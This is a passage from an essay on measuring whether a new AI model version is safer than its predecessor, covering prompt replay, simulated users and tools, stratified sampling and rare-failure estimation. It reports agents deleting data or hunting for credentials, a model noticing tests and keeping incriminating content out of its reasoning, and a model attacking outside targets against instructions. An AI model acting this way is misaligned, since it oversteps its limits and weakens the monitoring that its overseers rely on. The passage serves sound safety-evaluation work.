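Replaying the prompts shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows how that text affects users who didn't pick their model. This result doesn't require the large log, which can only make the estimates more precise.

Suppose half of the people who send borderline prompts have bad intentions, and a detailed answer causes harm only when one of them receives it. In a replay, the predecessor gives detailed answers to 1% of borderline prompts and the new version to 0.6%. In the experiment, half of all detailed answers cause harm, so the harm rates are 0.5% and 0.3%, as in the example. If users with bad intentions mostly chose the predecessor, the log would exaggerate this gap because of the same confounding as in the earlier example of disguised prompts.

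The theorem assumes that the replay reproduces what the model would write in the real product, and that outcomes mean the same thing in each source of data. It allows a user's hidden characteristics to affect the choice of model and the outcome, but not the text of the response once the prompt and the model are fixed. For an average over all prompts, the experiment also needs the same mix of prompts as the target distribution.

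The most important condition for the developer is that the experiment must have included the prompts and kinds of response that appear in the replay. Its staged release was a randomised experiment only for ordinary and borderline prompts. The developer can replay the dangerous prompts and collect the new version's answers, but it has no unbiased outcomes with which to score them. To get those outcomes, it would have to randomly let strangers have the new version's answers to dangerous requests, which the classifier is meant to prevent.

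The developer therefore has to rely on graders who judge the text and assume the user intends harm. This assumption reduces accuracy only a little for instructions to build a biological weapon, which are harmful whoever asks, but more for exploit code, whose harm depends more on who is asking.

Jin and Syrgkanis also tested ways of using the large log to improve precision. In a task of recommending one of 20 models to summarise a news article, the log helped when the experiment had only 20 outcomes. With 200 outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better than the methods that used the log. They built both the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries, so the tests involved no real users. They advise developers to confirm any decision with a live randomised evaluation.

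### Conversations that would have gone differently

Deployment simulation regenerates a single response. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But those forecasts covered everyday ChatGPT traffic, and people who want something dangerous often rephrase a request after a refusal. Suppose the predecessor refused a request and the user tried again with a cover story. The second message makes sense only as a reply to that refusal, so replaying it misses the failure if the new version would have complied with the first request.

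Earlier turns can also influence the response directly. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for calling software functions during a conversation, gives each model a fixed history written by human annotators. The paper lists as a limitation that a model may imitate the style of that history and learn from its correct steps, which would inflate its scores on later turns. In a safety replay, a new version might likewise become more careful after reading several careful refusals by its predecessor, or less careful if the predecessor had already complied.

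Some failures only appear as a conversation develops. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, criticise benchmarks that fix the user's messages before the tested model has responded. In one of their scenarios, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows request by request into a system for a large company, and the simulated user then asks for a timeline to build it in a couple of months. The correct answer is to reject the timeline, but the tested model provided the plan even though it recognised how complex the project had become. A person could work towards a dangerous request just as gradually, and any one message might look harmless when replayed alone.

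One possible remedy is to simulate a user who reacts to the new version's answers. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built such a user from 89 recorded sessions with coding agents. For each session, a language model lists what the user wanted, what they would accept as success and what led them to make each request. The simulated user then objects to a mistake only if the new agent makes it.

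To test their simulated user, Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should make the second agent look better, and theirs did so 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simulator that worked from a script of the recorded messages did so 56% of the time, not significantly better than chance. When the new agent departed from the recorded session, the scripted user mostly accepted whatever it did or told it to continue.

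For dangerous requests, a passive simulated user like this would probably make the new version look safer than it is, because a real attacker would keep pushing. Even the better simulator's replies scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and in about half of its replays it asked for extra work that the real user never requested.

### Agents, tools and models that notice tests

Replay is harder for an agent that runs commands, edits files and uses the internet. The files and websites may have changed since the recording, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the replay is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that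 saw a real and a simulated run side by side picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this extra information.

OpenAI used the same approach in Astra's system card to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had both versions produce the final turn of each. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not have expected and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

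Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would bias the comparison in favour of the new version if it suspects tests more often. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had shown signs of awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer flags.

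That check can only remove suspicions that a model wrote down. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. The monitor relied on that reasoning to judge misalignment, so it might also have missed more of Astra's bad actions. If it caught 80% of Sol's and 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 91 and 57, a reduction of 38%. Astra's advantage would disappear entirely only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching its bad actions as Sol's. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

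Evaluation awareness was much less of a problem in ordinary chats. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or a test, it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of those from traditional evaluations. This is a strong reason to replay real prompts instead of writing new ones, at least where the model doesn't need tools.

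Dangerous requests to agents may be the hardest to replay convincingly, because the simulator has to invent a target for the attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked because it thought the targets weren't real, the test would overstate the danger of releasing it.

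### Missing logs and retired models

A developer may be unable to replay some prompts because it promised to delete the conversations or because its privacy rules forbid using them. OpenAI's simulations used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model have a reason to refuse, so the dangerous prompts that remain could come from careless users. The developer could at least count how many flagged prompts it cannot replay.

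The old version may also be unavailable. Outside researchers usually lose access to it when the developer withdraws it from the API, though the developer can keep the weights.

A developer that wants to know whether users are safer than they were last year has to preserve the version those users had, with its settings. Keeping the weights alone isn't enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any later updates. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

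## Sampling dangerous prompts on purpose

Replay can only use dangerous prompts that users have sent. A developer can also collect such prompts deliberately and put far more of them in a test than everyday traffic would supply. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this for failures too rare to appear in a simulated deployment, then correcting for the skewed sample.

The standard method is *stratified sampling*. The evaluator divides the target distribution into prompt types, draws a chosen number of prompts from each, runs both versions on every prompt, and weights each type's result by its share of the target distribution, as in the formula for D.

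Suppose the developer in the example tests 100 prompts of each type. Dangerous prompts make up a third of the test but only 0.1% of the target distribution, so each one gets a weight of 0.003, while each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 2.97. These are importance weights, like those for a log, but the evaluator set them by choosing how many prompts to draw, so nobody has to estimate them as an outsider would with a log. Every type also has a nonzero exposure probability unless the evaluator leaves it out.

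Without the weights, the predecessor's expected harm rate over the 300 test prompts is 1.84%, about 95 times its true rate of 0.0194%. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect grievances in text, warns that a pooled score over an arbitrary mix of groups "estimates no well-defined quantity". An even split across groups is still useful for measuring each group with similar precision, which is why *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used one to check an AI judge.

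### How many dangerous prompts

If the new version gives no harmful response to 24 dangerous prompts drawn at random from that type, the developer can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below the break-even rate of 11.75%. At that rate, 24 harmless answers in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.8825^24 ≈ 0.0498). The developer would need 59 harmless answers in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the threshold for removing the classifier, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

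A uniform sample of traffic would need about 24,000 prompts to contain 24 dangerous ones on average, and about 33,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least 24.

A test of 24 prompts is cheap, but a safe version can easily fail it. If the new version's true rate is 5%, the same as its predecessor's, it has only a 29% chance of getting through without a harmful response. Larger tests can allow a few failures and still rule out 11.75% with 95% confidence:

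| Dangerous prompts tested | Harmful responses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 62% | 29% |
| 39 | 1 | 82% | 41% |
| 52 | 2 | 91% | 51% |
| 120 | 8 | over 99% | 85% |

The developer has to choose a row of the table before starting, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it adds prompts after each failure until the version passes. To allow for uncertainty in the break-even rate, the developer could aim to rule out 7.2%, the lower end of that rate's interval, which takes 41 answers, all harmless.

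If six of 120 prompts drew harmful responses, the estimated harm rate would be 5% and D would be −6.75 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about −12.7 to −0.8. The 120 prompts and the million-prompt log contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

A deliberate sample saves this many prompts only if the developer has the log for the other prompts. A developer that had to measure everything in one test of 30,000 prompts would get the most precise estimate of D by giving each type a number of prompts proportional to its share times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The test would then include about 700 dangerous prompts, instead of the 30 in a uniform sample. This would reduce the standard error of D only from about 10.2 to 7.6 per 100,000, because harmful answers to ordinary prompts are also rare. The best use of a deliberate sample is therefore to fill the missing cell.

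### The type's share and its members

The calculation so far treats 0.1% as the exact share of dangerous prompts. Only a uniform sample of traffic can measure this share, because the evaluator chooses how many dangerous prompts to include in a deliberate sample. If staff read 20,000 random prompts and found 20 dangerous ones, the true share could be from about 0.06% to 0.15%. The break-even rate would be about 16% at the low end of that range and 9.4% at the high end. The share matters less as the two versions' rates on dangerous prompts get closer, and not at all if they are equal.

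Finding the prompts is a bigger problem. Developers usually rely on a classifier to find them. If only 37.1% of its flags were correct, as with the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, 24 flagged prompts would include about nine dangerous ones, and harmless answers to those nine would only rule out harm rates above 28%. The developer would need about 65 flagged prompts to get 24 dangerous ones, and someone would have to remove the false alarms.

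Misses are harder to deal with. The new version could fail on every dangerous prompt that the classifier missed, even if it never failed on one that the classifier recognised. With the Codex monitor's miss rate of 22%, the new version's harm rate would then be almost twice the break-even rate. The developer therefore also has to sample prompts that the classifier passed. The grievance study similarly takes a separate sample of sentences in which its dictionary found almost nothing. In the example, though, only about one unflagged prompt in 4,500 would be dangerous.

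Classifier scores can make this search faster. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides cases into bands and samples the most informative cases in each band more heavily. The bands protect the estimate if the scores are badly calibrated. OpenAI's LASER tool, which has a similar purpose, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out useful data for safety evaluation. To keep the estimate unbiased, every prompt must have a nonzero chance of selection, and the evaluator has to record that chance.

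The grader also makes mistakes. If it misses one harmful response in five, the developer needs 31 answers graded harmless, instead of 24, to rule out a failure rate of 11.75%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects the measured failure rate for the grader's errors separately for each group, because a grader may be reliable on easy cases but not on hard ones. If the developer has only checked the grader on everyday prompts, its error rates on dangerous ones could be quite different.

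### Test sets built from past failures

The easiest dangerous prompts to collect are those that have already made the predecessor misbehave. They are realistic and difficult, but they bias the comparison.

Suppose every dangerous prompt has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer from either version. The developer runs the predecessor once on 10,000 of them and keeps the 500 that drew harmful answers as a test set. The predecessor's recorded failure rate on this set is 100%. The new version fails on about 25 of the 500, or 5%, so it looks 20 times safer although the two are equally bad. The comparison is biased because the developer chose the prompts using only the predecessor's failures, which were partly bad luck.

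Rerunning the predecessor fixes this case, because it too will fail on about 25 of the 500 prompts. But a rerun removes only the effect of luck. Suppose instead that the predecessor always fails on the same 500 prompts and the new version always fails on a different 500. Both still have a harm rate of 5%, but the predecessor fails on the whole test set and the new version on none of it, however often the developer reruns the test. Real models probably fall somewhere between these cases, as Chang and colleagues' results suggest.

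Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models to filter four sets of reading and reasoning questions, each time keeping only those that were difficult for one chosen model. All the models tended to score lower on the filtered sets, but their ranking changed with the choice of filtering model. Models built from the same base as the filtering model did much worse, even though the researchers had trained them separately, so luck in a single run can't explain the result. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Something similar could happen with safety prompts if many past "failures" were borderline judgements by a grader.

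For its Astra system card, for example, OpenAI tested resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) with attacks that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the older models' lower refusal rates are "expected" for this reason. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which checks whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it learned from but does not remove the bias against the older models. A separate test, in which attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns, is fairer to the older models, and Astra did better than they did there too.

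Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of past failures, has the same bias. Such a set is still useful for checking whether a new version has fixed known problems, but it can't show which version is safer overall. Adding prompts that caused the new version to fail would balance the set only if the developer had searched equally hard for both versions' failures.

Choosing the prompts before seeing any answers is safer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that combines real users' questions, questions written by experts and synthetic ones that fill the gaps. Its builders aim to keep 65% of the prompts the same from one round to the next. They lock this core before each run and don't change it based on how models perform.

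### Failures that are rare on every prompt

A model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The number of answers drawn could also change which of two models looked safer.

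For D, one answer to each of many prompts is usually enough, since the harm rate is an average over prompts. But if the typical chance of harm is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no harmful answers, which matters when the failure is severe. Sampling more answers to each prompt helps find rare failures, but 100 answers to each of 24 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 2,400 prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests without trying to make them more effective, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.

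They measure small probabilities by importance sampling over answers. They make a less safe copy of the model, collect answers from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose half of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers directly from the original would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

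This is the same weighting that performed badly when Landesberg and Narayan applied it to logs from other models. Here, the evaluators chose the model they sampled from and adjusted it to stay close to the original. They can also make sure that it could write anything the original might write, so response support holds by design. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer answers and broadly matched those from 10,000 direct samples per request. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the tests covered single requests to models that don't reason before answering.

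Another approach mixes the model with a less safe variant in varying proportions. Researchers measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at proportions where compliance is common. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone. In a test on a small Qwen model, this method identified which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as direct sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer answers.

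That result is about sorting requests into two groups, so it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the variant never does, mixing in more of the variant won't make that failure more common, and the extrapolation will miss it.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many answers at once, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how they seem to be developing. They continue more answers from the sparse groups and fewer from the crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, although a poor grouping makes it noisier.

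On one story prompt, a small model wrote something toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. For that prompt, the best settings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Their average estimate over 40 runs was within 1% to 4% of the reference rate, while Angell and colleagues' method overestimated it by 35%. I wouldn't read much into that gap, because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million attempts and could easily be off by a quarter. Single runs of every method also varied by more than the probability being estimated.

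Their test of a changed definition of harm is more informative. They lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing answers. At the lowest threshold, the two methods that deliberately sample harmful answers underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the better versions of their own method were within about 2%. A sampler aimed at the old kind of harm rarely produces the new kind, which leaves a gap in the evidence much like that from a missing prompt type. A developer that revises its safety policy between versions therefore can't simply regrade such samples under the new policy.

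The worst prompt in a deployment of millions will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse. They call the chance that a prompt draws a particular harmful answer its *elicitation probability*, p. They take the ten prompts with the highest values in a test set and fit a straight line:

−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

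Here p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n prompts, and c and d come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the logarithm of p by the same factor. If the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7 (0.2%) among 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.8 (1.7%) among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for hazardous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Underestimates are more worrying for safety because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, they can miss real failures,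 while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditing effort.

An error of up to a factor of ten is too large to rank two similar versions, though the forecast might still reveal a sharp deterioration. The forecast is also for the worst prompt, whereas D measures an average. Most of the tests tracked one fixed harmful answer instead of all harmful answers, and none went beyond three orders of magnitude.

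Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to a new model will violate that assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

None of these methods helps with a prompt type that nobody has collected. Repeated sampling, less safe copies and extrapolation all start from a prompt or a collection of similar prompts. Stratified sampling can only weight the types on the evaluator's list, so a missing type contributes nothing to D, even though the listed shares may add up to 100%. Williams and colleagues note that when a model gets new tools, old conversations may never call for the abilities that make the new failures possible. Someone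 has to write or find the first examples of a new kind of attack before anyone can measure how an always-on agent handles it.
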